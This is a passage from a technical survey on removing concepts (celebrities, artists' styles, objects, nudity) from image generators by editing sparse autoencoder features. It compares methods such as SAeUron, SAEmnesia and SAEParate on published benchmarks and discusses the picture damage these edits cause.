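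All five celebrity templates contain the person's name, so this experiment doesn't show whether ItD would catch a description like "the 42nd president of the United States", which refers to Bill Clinton but shares no token with his name.

Removing 100 artists' styles together gave a similar result, with an FID of 1.07 on the DiffusionDB prompts. The CLIP score, which estimates how well a picture fits its prompt, fell from 29.7 to 19.9 on prompts for the removed artists. This is a weaker measure of removal, because a picture in a neutral style and an irrelevant picture can both score low. In sample pictures, editing any of blocks 6 to 10 sometimes produced a photograph of a person when the prompt asked for an artist's work and the original picture contained nobody.

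The nudity experiment used another SAE, with features selected from four words: "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual". On the I2P prompts, NudeNet's detections of exposed body parts fell from 743 with the base model to 18, although detections of male genitalia rose from 7 to 10. The CLIP score on COCO captions fell from 31.0 to 30.4, whereas removing celebrities had left it unchanged, probably because many captions describe people and some of these trigger the test.

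### Subtracting a concept from every prompt

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, also train an SAE on the text encoder, but they don't select features or test the prompt. The user describes the unwanted concept in words. For nudity the description was a list that included "naked", "exposed" and "topless". The SAE encodes this description, and the method adds the decoded result to the activations $\mathbf{x}$ of whatever prompt comes in:

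$$\mathbf{x} \;\leftarrow\; \mathbf{x} + \lambda\, W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}(\mathbf{x}_C)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_C$ holds the activations of the description, and $\lambda$ sets the direction and strength of the edit. A value of −0.5 subtracts half of the concept, while a positive value adds it, so the same SAE can also make a photograph wintry or a car blue. During training, the TopK rule limits the SAE to 32 of its 3,072 features per token. Kim and Ghadiyaram turn this rule off when steering because they found that it discards information needed for good pictures and effective removal. Any number of features can then contribute, so the edit loses much of the sparsity that makes an SAE easy to interpret.

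With Stable Diffusion v1.4, NudeNet found nudity in 17.8% of the pictures generated from the I2P prompts. Steering reduced this to 0.36%, or about 17 of 4,703 pictures. The SAE was trained on these same prompts, and layers, numbers of features and steering strengths were also compared by their I2P scores, so the 0.36% is the best of several settings on the test itself. Steering at the fourth layer instead of the tenth left nudity in 3.85% of the pictures, about ten times as many.

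A negative prompt, which is much simpler and needs no SAE, came close, leaving 0.74%, or about 35 pictures. It replaces the empty prompt in the unconditional pass with the unwanted words, so that guidance pushes the picture away from them. The gap between the two methods was larger on prompts designed to evade removal. To check whether the SAE was necessary, Kim and Ghadiyaram also tried simpler edits, such as subtracting the description's activations directly. Sample pictures from these edits show leftover nudity or poorer quality, but the paper reports no counts.

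The method subtracts the same amount of "nudity" from every prompt, including harmless ones such as a request for sheep in a field. On COCO captions, FID against real photographs rose from 16.7 to 18.7 and the CLIP score fell from 31.3 to 30.8. However, in a study with 22 participants and 50 harmless pictures, 44.7% of choices favoured the steered version and 44.9% the original. The authors note that high strengths can change an object's identity. For example, steering a scene towards winter also changed the style of a bench.

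### Removing objects from SDXL Turbo

Other researchers have stayed with the image network but used newer models. Viacheslav Surkov and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each of several blocks in SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL that can generate an image in one step. Each SAE receives only what its block adds to the activation, which is the block's output minus its input. In *ESSI*, Baker (2026) used these SAEs to remove each of the 20 UnlearnCanvas objects in turn, editing down.2.1, the last block before the middle of the U-Net.

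Baker wanted to avoid SAeUron's trial and error. A segmentation model first outlines the object in each training picture. The method then computes SAeUron's importance score only from patches inside the outlines, so the water around a jellyfish doesn't affect the score. Next, it finds the smallest number of features that a simple classifier needs to tell inside patches from outside ones almost as well as it could with all the features. A second classifier, trained on the raw activations, detects the object in individual patches. The method picks the weakest multiplier that leaves the object detectable in at most 5% of the patches where this classifier detected it before. The search doesn't need to generate any pictures and takes about one nine-thousandth as much computation as SAeUron's.

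| Features chosen by | Multiplier chosen by | UA | IRA | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker's method | Classifier | 67.6% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Baker's method | Trial and error | 82.7% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| SAeUron's method | Trial and error | 93.7% | 98.3% | 96.9% |

These are averages over the 20 objects with one random seed, and the trial and error used prompts in the same 50 styles as the test. Retained concepts survive in all three cases, so the difference is in removal. In the first row, the classifier detected almost no trace of the object in the activations at down.2.1, yet about a third of the finished pictures still showed it. Baker explains that later blocks and the text can restore a concept after the edit.

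Birds are the clearest example. The published figures imply that a multiplier of 0, which just switches the features off, was already enough to pass the classifier. That removed the bird from only about 2% of the bird pictures. A negative multiplier found by trial, which reverses the same features, removed it from at least 99%. This fits SAeUron's need for negative multipliers.

With SAeUron's selection, bears, cats, frogs, statues and waterfalls disappeared completely and the other objects remained intact. Removal worked worst on flames, which disappeared from roughly 40% of pictures. With Baker's own selection, about 98% of the pictures of humans still showed a human. Baker cautions that SDXL Turbo may not represent every concept with a few features.

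The same study tested whether the selected features could also add an object to a picture, which SAeUron had shown only for styles. It measured this by dividing the change in the classifier's score for the added object by the average change for the other 19 objects. The ratio was about 5 for cats but below 1 for rabbits, meaning that the edit changed the other objects' scores more, on average, than the rabbit's. The same features removed rabbits almost perfectly, so features that are good for removing a concept can still be poor for adding it.

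### One SAE for several blocks

Later blocks may restore a concept, which is a reason to edit several blocks at once. But if each block has its own SAE, the same concept has unrelated features in each block. In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) trained a single SAE with 10,240 features for four blocks of SDXL 1.0 and all 50 timesteps. Activations differ in scale and pattern between blocks, so a small adapter for each block adjusts them before they reach the shared encoder. Another component corrects for the timestep.

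Tracing the features through generation showed that a concept's activity shifts between blocks, so an edit at only one block would miss part of it. For most concepts, down.2.1 has the largest share of the activity, but its share falls as the picture develops, while the shares of the middle block and up.0.1 rise. For concepts such as a train or a horse, the leading features in the early block fade just as others in the later block become active.

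To remove a concept, the method picks ten features per block with SAeUron's score and subtracts a multiple of each from the block's output, with the multiple depending on the feature's rank. At the general setting of 10, ignoring the timestep weights, the top feature goes from strength $z$ to $z - 10z = -9z$, and the tenth goes to zero. A cap limits how much the edit can change the activation in any one step.

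On 142 of the I2P prompts, the unedited model produced 59 pictures in which NudeNet found exposed body parts. After the edit, it produced one, which showed a bare foot. The best competing method left 16, though Lei and Yao took that figure from another paper instead of running the method themselves. They report no retain accuracies and no measure of image quality, so how much the edit harms the pictures is unknown.

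The evidence for objects is a set of sample pictures covering 16 concepts, most of which disappear when suppressed. A suppressed horse can turn into a person with the same outline, because the early steps have already fixed the layout. When a green truck is suppressed, it vanishes but its colour spreads into the background.

Styles were harder to suppress, the opposite of what SAeUron found. Cyberpunk, Monet, ukiyo-e, Van Gogh and watercolour all weakened without disappearing, even with 50 features per block. When Lei and Yao tested the edit on the same prompts they had used to find the features, most of each style disappeared. They conclude that the right features are hard to find, since the neon light and reflections of cyberpunk are spread across the whole scene. Their filter for very common features can also discard some that carry the style. SAeUron's results may differ partly because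 the styles in UnlearnCanvas are more distinct. Another possible reason is that none of the four blocks is as late in the U-Net as up.1.2, where SAeUron found most of the style in its smaller model.

### Transformer generators

Many newer generators, including FLUX, remove noise with a transformer instead of a U-Net. Kim and Ghadiyaram applied their method to FLUX.1-dev by training an SAE on its text encoder, the language model T5-XXL. They show example pictures in which nudity disappears as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to about −0.3, but they don't report the removal rate or the effect on other prompts, so the evidence for FLUX is thin. It also covers only the text encoder, so it doesn't show whether suppressing features in the denoising transformer could remove a concept. SAEs for such transformers exist, including Lei and Yao's TIDE, which adjusts the SAE's input to the timestep, but Lei and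 Yao discuss TIDE as a tool for interpretation and give no unlearning results.

### The request and the picture

An SAE in the text encoder has access only to the prompt. If someone asks for a meadow at dawn and the U-Net adds a horse, because many meadows in its training images had one, the prompt may not activate any horse feature. ItD would then pass the prompt on unchanged. An SAE in the U-Net could still detect the horse, since its features activate on the patches where the horse appears.

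How much this matters depends on the target. A recognisable picture of a particular celebrity seldom appears unless the prompt asks for that person, so a text-side method can detect the target in the prompt. Nudity often appears unasked. The I2P prompts test this by avoiding explicit words, and both text-side methods still removed nearly all of it. By the middle of the text encoder, each token's vector also reflects the words before it, so features can respond to what a phrase suggests, not only to its individual words. These methods can therefore catch more than a list of banned words would, but the prompt still has to contain some hint of the target.

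A weakness of editing the U-Net is that the text embedding stays unchanged, so every later cross-attention block still receives the word "horse" at every timestep. This helps explain why image-side methods need large negative multipliers. A text-side edit changes the embedding before any of these blocks receives it.

The main advantage of editing on the image side is that edits can be local. A feature in the U-Net has a separate strength for each patch, so an edit can change the horse and leave the grass beside it unchanged, at least at that block. A change to the text affects the whole composition, as when the artists' works became photographs of people. Kim and Ghadiyaram list this as a limitation of their method and suggest letting users choose the region to steer.

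Text-side SAEs are easier to reuse. Several generators share the same few text encoders, so one SAE can in principle work for all of them, whereas a U-Net SAE is specific to one model. The best U-Net block for the SAE can also differ between models. For objects, it was up.1.1 in SAeUron's experiments and down.2.1 in SDXL Turbo.

The published nudity results don't show whether text-side or image-side edits remove more nudity, because the studies measured it differently. Tian and colleagues count body parts that NudeNet detects with a confidence of at least 0.6, Kim and Ghadiyaram count pictures with a cut-off of 0.45, and Lei and Yao use a different base model and 142 prompts instead of 4,703. A fair comparison would require testing both kinds of edit on the same model and prompts, including prompts that produce the unwanted content without any hint of it in their wording.

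## Why are some concepts hard to isolate, and can better training fix it?

Suppressing SAE features removes a concept cleanly only if the chosen features represent all of that concept and nothing else. An ordinary SAE is trained only to reconstruct its input accurately from a few active features, which doesn't ensure this separation. As a result, a single concept can spread over many features (feature splitting), and related concepts, such as cats and dogs, can use the same feature (feature sharing).

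Splitting a concept across several features and sharing a feature between concepts can both help an SAE rebuild activations. A patch with a dog's ear looks quite different from a patch with a paw, so separate features for ears and paws can rebuild them more accurately than one feature for dogs. But only about 32 features can be active on a patch, which makes it useful to have a fur feature that works for every furry animal. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that SAEs often let correlated attributes share features for this reason.

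### Remnants and damaged neighbours

Suppose someone wants to remove horses, and the SAE has one feature for horses' heads, one for horses' legs and one for short fur. These are invented strengths on three patches:

| Patch | Horse's head | Horse's legs | Short fur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of a horse | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Legs of a horse | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Back of a dog | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Switching off the head feature leaves the leg patch unchanged, and later blocks may complete the horse from there. Switching off both horse features still leaves the fur. If the method also switches off the fur feature, nothing of the horse remains, but the dog's back loses its only active feature. Switching off more features therefore removes more of the target but also does more damage to similar concepts. A negative multiplier makes this damage worse because it pushes the dog's fur feature below zero.

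SAeUron's importance score, which compares averages, does little to avoid selecting features that other concepts share. Suppose a fur feature averages 2.0 on each of the five furry animals among the benchmark's 20 objects (bears, cats, dogs, horses and rabbits) and 0 on the rest. Its average over the 19 objects other than horses is then 4 × 2.0 / 19 = 0.42. Suppose also that a mane feature averages 1.0 on horses and 0 elsewhere. If all feature strengths add up to 25, the fur feature scores (2.0 − 0.42) / 25 = 0.063 for horses and the mane feature scores 1.0 / 25 = 0.04, so fur ranks higher even though four other animals share it. ItD's stricter rule would exclude the fur feature, but then the fur would stay in pictures of horses.

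Measurements on SAeUron's SAE point to both problems. In *SAEmnesia*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) found that the most active feature for cats at 10 timesteps was also the most active for dogs, and that no single feature stood out for flowers, where the highest importance score was only 0.0166. Kim and colleagues trained simple classifiers to name the object from just the top-scoring features for each concept. The classifiers needed more features with SAeUron's SAE than with an SAE trained to keep concepts apart, and were still less accurate.

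### Similar, abstract and unseen concepts

Cywiński and Deja acknowledge that SAeUron struggles to remove a concept while keeping similar ones, as one would expect if similar concepts share features. They report that it also struggles with abstract concepts that lack distinct visual characteristics. Loneliness, for example, might affect the colours, the composition and a person's posture without appearing in any particular patch, so it's unlikely to have its own feature.

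Styles are much easier to isolate than objects, at least in UnlearnCanvas. Cywiński and Deja removed 49 of the 50 styles at once and used the remaining one to check for damage. Averaged over three random choices of styles, unlearning accuracy was 99.29%, in-domain retain accuracy was 96.67% and cross-domain retain accuracy was 95.00%. Features for different styles must overlap very little for this to work.

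But the SAE had trained on all of these styles. In another experiment, it trained on only 25 of them and then had to remove the other 25 as well. Kim and colleagues report that SAeUron's UA was 99.76% for the styles in the training data and 51.00% for the rest. So when a style was new to the SAE, about half of the pictures still showed it.

SAeUron can remove concepts missing from the SAE's training set only in a weak sense, although Cywiński and Deja cite their version of this experiment as evidence that it can. The retained styles also suffered, with an IRA of 99.23% within the familiar half and 67.38% within the unfamiliar half. The objects in the pictures were largely unaffected, as CRA stayed at 98%. A likely explanation for the damage to styles is that an unfamiliar style has no feature of its own, so the SAE represents it with features learned from other styles. Suppressing those features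 would remove only part of the target and would also damage other unfamiliar styles that depend on them.

### Binding each concept to one feature

SAEmnesia, which its authors presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, uses labels to counter splitting. Cassano and colleagues start from an ordinary trained SAE at block up.1.1. For each of 70 concepts (20 objects and 50 styles), they find the feature with the highest importance score and assign the concept to it. They then continue training with extra terms in the loss:

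$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \beta\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{CA}} + \eta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DC}}) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{1}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}$ is the usual reconstruction loss. The concept assignment loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CA}}$ pushes up the assigned features whenever their concepts are in the picture. For one training example it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CA}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{c\,\in\,T} -\log \sigma(v_{i_c})$$

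where $T$ is the set of concepts present, $i_c$ is the feature assigned to concept $c$, $v_{i_c}$ is the encoder's value for it before the TopK rule, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a dog in Cartoon style, $T$ contains "Dogs" and "Cartoon". If the dog feature has a value of 0, its part of the sum is 0.69, and if the value rises to 3 it drops to 0.05.

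The $\mathcal{L}_1$ term penalises the total strength of all features, which should discourage others from also carrying the dog. The decorrelation loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DC}}$ is meant to keep objects and styles apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DC}} = \frac{1}{|O|\,|S|}\sum_{i\,\in\,O}\sum_{j\,\in\,S}\rho(\mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{a}_j)$$

Here $O$ and $S$ are the features assigned to objects and styles, and $\rho(\mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{a}_j)$ is the correlation between the values of two such features across a batch. The best weights were $\beta = 3$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$. With $\beta = 10$, which puts too much weight on the labels, the images came out completely white.

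The training concentrated the concepts. The top score for flowers rose from 0.0166 to 0.0404, and a nearest-neighbour classifier given only the top feature for each object was almost as accurate as one given all the features.

Neither loss directly discourages two objects from sharing a feature. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CA}}$ includes only concepts that are present, so it doesn't penalise a dog feature for being active on a cat, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DC}}$ compares objects with styles but never with other objects. In the main version of SAEmnesia, cats and dogs still had the same top feature at 10 timesteps, as many as before. Cassano and colleagues list interference between similar concepts as a limitation and suggest decorrelating similar pairs more strongly.

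### What the 96.67% and 9.22% measure

The claim that SAEmnesia needs 96.67% less hyperparameter search is based on the number of setting combinations to test. Cassano and colleagues assume that, for each concept, a SAeUron user would test 7 multipliers with each of 30 possible numbers of features, or 210 combinations. SAEmnesia always uses one feature, so only the 7 multipliers need testing. However, SAeUron's published settings for the 20 objects include only ten different numbers of features. Testing just those ten would take 70 trials, which would reduce the saving to 90%. Styles need no search with SAeUron, because one setting works for all of them. SAEmnesia also takes longer to train, at 385 milliseconds per step instead of 71.

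The 9.22% gain is a difference in percentage points, on the average of UA, IRA and CRA for objects. The baseline is SAeUron as Cassano and colleagues ran it from the public checkpoints, and it did much worse there than in other reports:

| Objects | UA | IRA | CRA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEmnesia | 94.65% | 91.39% | 88.48% | 91.51% |
| SAeUron, published by Cywiński and Deja | 78.82% | 95.47% | 95.58% | 89.96% |
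| SAeUron, measured by Kim and colleagues | 77.35% | 95.68% | 95.20% | 89.41% |
| SAeUron, measured by Cassano and colleagues | 87.16% | 85.57% | 74.14% | 82.29% |

The gain shrinks to about 1.6 points against SAeUron's published average. SAEmnesia removes far more of the target but keeps less of everything else, by 4 points of IRA and 7 of CRA. Two of the three measurements of SAeUron agree closely, so the low baseline probably reflects how Cassano and colleagues ran it. Small differences mean little because an appendix lists different scores for what should be the same SAEmnesia model (a UA of 91.75% and an IRA of 93.16%), and UA varied by 2.6 points (one standard deviation) across four random seeds.

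Removing several objects is harder. After removing nine objects in sequence, SAEmnesia had a UA of 92.4% and SAeUron had 64%. But the average of IRA and CRA fell to 60.9% for SAEmnesia and 48.4% for SAeUron, so both damaged a large share of the pictures they should have preserved.

Nudity is a useful test of the one-feature rule because the training data contained only two prompts for it. Suppressing one feature left 47 detections on the I2P prompts, compared with 18 for SAeUron. Suppressing two features with a multiplier of −600 left 9. SAeUron used 205 features, so the labels concentrated the concept, though not in a single feature. Cassano and colleagues suggest that nudity was too rare in the training data to be concentrated further.

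The evidence from SDXL Turbo, a newer generator, is weak. UA was 63.63% and IRA only 45.15%. An ordinary SAE removed just 13.92% in the same comparison, but Baker reached 93.7% on the same generator by using ordinary SAEs with SAeUron's method. The ordinary SAE's low figure therefore reflects this set-up more than it reflects training without labels.

### Guided features in language models

Researchers have also used labels to improve SAEs for language models. In *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) condition an SAE's features on labelled concepts during training and call the result a Guided Sparse Autoencoder (G-SAE). They tested it on detecting toxic text, identifying writing styles and recognising private attributes. They report that G-SAE isolates concepts better and allows finer steering with less loss of quality.

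They also propose a way to measure isolation, the Feature Monosemanticity Score. In the code that Härle and colleagues published, the score is

$$\text{score} = a_0 \cdot \frac{m_{\text{local}} + m_{\text{global}}}{2}, \qquad m_{\text{global}} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k - a_0)$$

where $a_0$ is an initial classification accuracy and $a_1, \dots, a_K$ are accuracies from a cumulative series, presumably as the classifier gets more features. If one feature already gives 90% and the later accuracies average 95%, $m_{\text{global}}$ is 0.95. If one feature gives only 60%, it is 0.65. A split concept therefore scores badly. A measure of this kind would help in choosing an SAE for an image generator, but the G-SAE experiments cover only language models.

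### Separating concepts by contrast

Kim and colleagues handle neighbouring concepts differently. They train their SAE, called SAEParate, so that each concept has a different overall pattern of features, though one concept can still use several features. They use contrastive learning, which pulls examples with the same label together and pushes examples with different labels apart.

Each example here is a whole feature map at one timestep, reduced to a single list of feature strengths. A plain average over the patches would count the background as much as the object. SAEmnesia has a similar weakness, because it labels every patch according to the prompt, and a patch of sky in a picture of a dog therefore counts as a dog. SAEParate uses the U-Net's own cross-attention to find the relevant patches:

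$$\mathbf{r} = \sum_{p} \alpha_p\,\mathbf{z}_p$$

The weight $\alpha_p$ is the attention that patch $p$ gives to the concept's tokens in the prompt, as a share of the total over all patches, and $\mathbf{z}_p$ holds the patch's feature strengths before the TopK rule. Rescaling $\mathbf{r}$ to length 1 gives $\mathbf{u}$, so the product $\mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{u}_j$ measures how similar two examples are. The contrastive loss over a batch of $N$ examples is

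$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j\,\in\,P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_k/\tau)}$$

where $P(i)$ is the set of other examples with the same label as $i$, and $\tau = 0.07$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. Every batch includes pairs from neighbouring timesteps of the same concept, so each example has at least one partner.

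If a dog example is compared with one other dog, at a similarity of 0.8, and one cat, at 0.7, the fraction inside the logarithm is 0.81 and the loss is 0.21. If training lowers the cat's similarity to 0.2, the loss falls below 0.001. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$, with $\lambda = 0.1$ for objects and 0.01 for styles.

SAEParate's encoder also has an extra hidden layer with a smooth non-linear function called GeLU, which lets it separate patterns that a single matrix multiplication can't. The decoder stays linear, so each feature is still a direction that one can subtract. Kim and colleagues tested the parts separately on one-eighth of the training prompts:

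| Objects, reduced training data | UA | IRA | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 58.14% | 96.74% | 97.45% |
| Extra layer only | 47.55% | 96.69% | 97.53% |
| Contrastive loss only | 83.82% | 95.23% | 91.55% |
| Both, with a plain average over patches | 79.41% | 97.28% | 95.56% |
| Both, with attention weights | 95.59% | 96.48% | 93.46% |

The extra layer doesn't help without the contrastive loss, and attention weighting raises UA by 16 points. In every row with the contrastive loss, stronger removal comes with a lower CRA.

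With the full training data, SAEParate scored 95.20% UA, 95.91% IRA and 94.26% CRA on objects, an average of 95.12%. That is about 5 points above SAeUron's published average, and nearly all of the gain comes from better removal. On styles, SAEParate scored 99.60% UA, 99.24% IRA and 98.30% CRA. It trained for 40 passes through the object data, eight times as many as SAeUron, but giving SAeUron 40 passes didn't improve its results.

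The settings changed even more than the scores. SAEParate used between one and four features per object and never selected the same feature for two objects. For 18 of the 20 objects, the multiplier was between −0.1 and −1, whereas SAeUron had needed −5 to −30. The exceptions were flames (−5) and jellyfish (−10), the same two objects that Cassano and colleagues found difficult because they blend into the style of the picture. The actual change also depends on each feature's average strength, but a multiplier of −0.1 suggests that SAEParate had to do little more than switch the features off. If so, the strong reversals in SAeUron mostly compensated for features that didn't represent the whole object.

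SAEParate also preserved other concepts better over several removals. As architectures, bears, birds, butterflies and cats were removed one after another, the average of IRA and CRA fell from 98% to 5% for SAeUron, but was still 88% for SAEParate after the fifth object. SAeUron's UA was 98% or more for all five, because such badly damaged pictures count as successful removals. SAEParate removed the objects less evenly, with a UA of 98% for architectures and 67% for butterflies.

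All this slightly worsens reconstruction. In the test with reduced training data, the unexplained variance rose from 0.172 to 0.217.

### Removing dogs only from cartoons

The hardest test of separation is to remove a combination, such as dogs in Cartoon style, while keeping cartoons of other things and dogs in other styles. UnlearnCanvas has 50 such targets. It measures how well the model can still generate other objects in the target's style (style consistency), the target's object in other styles (object consistency), and combinations that share neither (unrelated prompting).

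For this task, Kim and colleagues trained a separate SAE that treats two examples as the same concept only if both style and object match. A near miss matches in only one of the two, as a cartoon flower or a watercolour dog does with a cartoon dog. The loss counts each near miss four times in its denominator, so training puts the most pressure on separating the combinations that are easiest to confuse.

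| Removing style–object combinations | UA | Style consistency | Object consistency | Unrelated prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 63.00% | 16.98% | 75.84% | 71.90% |
| SAEmnesia | 81.00% | 59.58% | 11.18% | 54.60% |
| SAEParate | 94.11% | 93.49% | 91.66% | 98.82% |

When the target combined a style and an object, SAeUron destroyed most of the pictures that shared its style, and SAEmnesia destroyed most of those that shared its object. This is expected, because removing cartoon dogs by suppressing a feature for cartoons and a feature for dogs also affects other cartoons or other dogs, unless the method suppresses the features only where both are active.

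SAEmnesia wasn't built for this task, though. Kim and colleagues adapted it by assigning each combination to its own feature and switching off the decorrelation loss. More importantly, they trained SAEParate using a list of the 50 combinations, out of 1,000 possible, that it would later have to remove. Only those 50 form matching pairs in the loss, and they make up at least a fifth of every batch. The results show that an SAE can learn to isolate combinations listed in advance. It is still unknown whether it would do as well with the other 950.

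### What the labels cost

In UnlearnCanvas, every prompt names the object and the style, so labeling takes no extra work. Outside the benchmark, someone has to choose which concepts to label before training starts, and a painter whose style isn't on the list may ask for its removal a year later. Training with labels therefore gives up one of the main attractions of SAEs, which is that a single SAE, trained once without labels, can serve for any later request.

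Cassano and colleagues suggest two ways to remove a concept that was not included in the SAE's training. One is to train a new SAE that includes it. The other, much like SAeUron's method, is to suppress the existing feature with the highest importance score for the concept. They tested the second on the 25 styles left out of training. Training with labels for the other 25 styles made almost no difference, with a UA of 53.07% compared with 50.69% when they ran SAeUron themselves.

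SAEParate did better, with a UA of 72.60% on the unfamiliar styles, so learning to separate some concepts apparently helps a little with others. IRA among those styles was only 68.49%, about the same as SAeUron's. Kim and colleagues also claim that SAEParate does less damage to other content, based on a CRA over all 50 styles of 97.40%, compared with 80.74% for SAeUron. But they also report a CRA of about 98% for SAeUron on each half of the styles separately, so the 80.74% is hard to explain and the advantage may not be real.

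The labels don't have to name every concept. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues tried to remove golden retrievers while keeping 13 other dog breeds, labelling the retrievers "forget" and all the rest "retain". Their method removed all the retrievers and kept 77.2% of the other dogs, while SAeUron removed 75.0% of the retrievers and kept only 33.1% of the others. Using two labels avoids labelling each breed, but it ties the SAE to one target, so each new request would need another round of training. Training the object SAE took 46 hours on an NVIDIA B200, a data-centre card far more powerful than the workstation card used to train SAeUron's.

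Labels had mixed effects in a preliminary test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium Turbo, whose denoising network is a transformer. Unlearning accuracy rose from 43.3% with SAeUron to 71.7% with SAEParate, but accuracy on retained objects fell from 70.8% to 60.3%. The classifiers came from UnlearnCanvas and may not suit this generator's images, so the comparison between the two methods is more informative than the absolute scores.

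Some of the improvement may be possible without labels. A Matryoshka SAE nests its features in groups and trains the smaller groups to rebuild the activation on their own. This encourages broad features to stay whole as the SAE adds finer ones. Kim and colleagues found that, with the reduced training data, a Matryoshka SAE raised UA on objects from the ordinary SAE's 58.14% to 81.18%, more than half the way to SAEParate's 95.59%. CRA fell from 97.45% to 91.06%, lower than SAEParate's. Nobody has yet reported how a Matryoshka SAE handles the 25 unfamiliar styles, where a method that needs no labels would be most useful.

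## Does suppressing features damage the picture?

Suppressing features often damages the picture, at least when the target is an object. Cassano and colleagues, who had developed SAEmnesia, later tested four SAE methods for visible damage. In *Look But Don't Touch*, they report that 43% to 61% of the pictures had blobs, blank areas or similar faults. They conclude that SAE features are good for finding a concept but poorly suited to changing it.

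### Activations outside the normal range

Cassano and colleagues attribute the damage to out-of-distribution activations, meaning ones unlike those the model produces in normal use. The blocks after the SAE learned to process ordinary activations, and their training doesn't determine how they handle others. Any error also carries into later timesteps, because each one starts from the grid the previous one produced.

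SAeUron's suppression rule can change an activation drastically because it multiplies a feature's strength by both the negative multiplier and the feature's average. As an invented example, suppose an activation has a length of 100 and a selected feature has a strength of 15 on it and an average of 3 on pictures of the concept. A multiplier of −20 changes the strength to −20 × 3 × 15 = −900. If the feature is perpendicular to the rest of the activation, the new length is

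$$\sqrt{100^2 - 15^2 + 900^2} \approx 905$$

Switching the feature off would give a length of 99, and a multiplier of −1 would give 109.

The measured lengths follow the same pattern. Most original activations had a length of around 100, while some of those after suppression reached 1,000. Cassano and colleagues collected activations at each method's smallest, median and largest multiplier. They compared the individual numbers in each activation, and its overall length, with the original distributions. These are the shares that fell outside at the median multiplier:

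| Method | Individual numbers | Lengths |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 51.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 44.7% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 99.5% |
| Ordinary SAE on SDXL Turbo | 83.7% | 100% |

G-SAE is the guided autoencoder that Härle and colleagues designed for language models, applied here to Stable Diffusion.

### How many pictures have artifacts

Cassano and colleagues counted damaged pictures using Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, an openly available model that answers questions about images. They told it to label a picture bad if it had a large blob that didn't match the surrounding style, was mostly one flat colour, or showed a faint ghostly shape on an empty background. Abstract or noisy pictures were acceptable if their style was consistent.

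When no unlearning was applied, the model found artifacts in 2% of 1,020 pictures from Stable Diffusion and 1% of those from SDXL Turbo. With unlearning, the rate was 57% for SAeUron, 49.8% for SAEmnesia, 43.1% for G-SAE and 61% for the SAE on SDXL Turbo.

These artifact rates only partly match the distribution measurements. G-SAE gave nearly every activation an abnormal length, yet it produced the fewest artifacts of the four methods. Abnormal length alone therefore doesn't predict how bad the picture will look, and four methods are too few to show which property of the activations does.

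The multiplier doesn't predict which removals damage the most pictures either. SAeUron damaged 98.0% of the pictures when it removed birds, 88.2% for cats and 74.5% for bears, but only 31.4% for humans, even though birds have a milder multiplier than humans and use a similar number of features. The difference probably comes from how strongly the selected features are active, which also affects the size of the edit.

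Eighteen people then judged 150 pictures from the base model, SAEmnesia and a replacement method described below. They agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance).

| Pictures judged to have artifacts | Base model | SAEmnesia | Replacement method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of people | 0% | 90.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 10.0% | 39.5% | 14.0% |

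People and the automatic judge ranked the three groups in the same order but gave different rates of damage. The judge missed more than half of the damage that people saw in SAEmnesia's pictures, and it flagged a tenth of the base model's pictures, which people found acceptable. Its rates are useful for comparing methods, but the true share of damaged pictures could be much higher than 50%. People rated no other suppression method, so it's unclear whether the judge misses as much damage in pictures from SAeUron or G-SAE.

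Nudity removal had an even higher rate. When SAEmnesia suppressed its single nudity feature, the automatic judge found artifacts in 98% of the pictures.

In the paper introducing SAEmnesia, Cassano and colleagues made the sample pictures with a multiplier of −1 and suppressed the feature only during the last 25 timesteps "to reduce artifacts". For the benchmark, they used multipliers that averaged −6.6 and suppressed the feature at every timestep, so the benchmark pictures probably look worse than the samples.

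### Replacing patches instead of suppressing features

Cassano and colleagues propose patch embedding replacement (PER), which uses the SAE only to find the object. The method repeats three steps during generation:

1. The SAE encodes the feature map, and the target's selected features mark the patches that contain the object.
2. The marked area grows by a fixed number of patches, called the padding, because an object also influences the patches around it.
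3. Each marked patch receives a copy of the activation from another patch, chosen at random among the unmarked ones in the same feature map.

On a 16 × 16 map, an object that covers 4 × 4 patches takes up 6% of the area. Padding of 1 would extend this to 6 × 6 patches, or 14%, and padding of 2 to 8 × 8, or 25%. The copies might come from the grass, the sky or a brick wall behind the object. PER needs no additional training and no negative multiplier, so it avoids the search for one, which covers six to nine values per concept for the four methods.

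PER inserts only activations that the model has just computed for other positions. Cassano and colleagues found that the distribution of the inserted activations closely matches that of all patches, but this is almost inevitable for copies from the same map. The comparison doesn't show whether their new arrangement is normal. A patch of sky in the middle of a lawn could still disrupt later blocks, so the finished pictures are better evidence.

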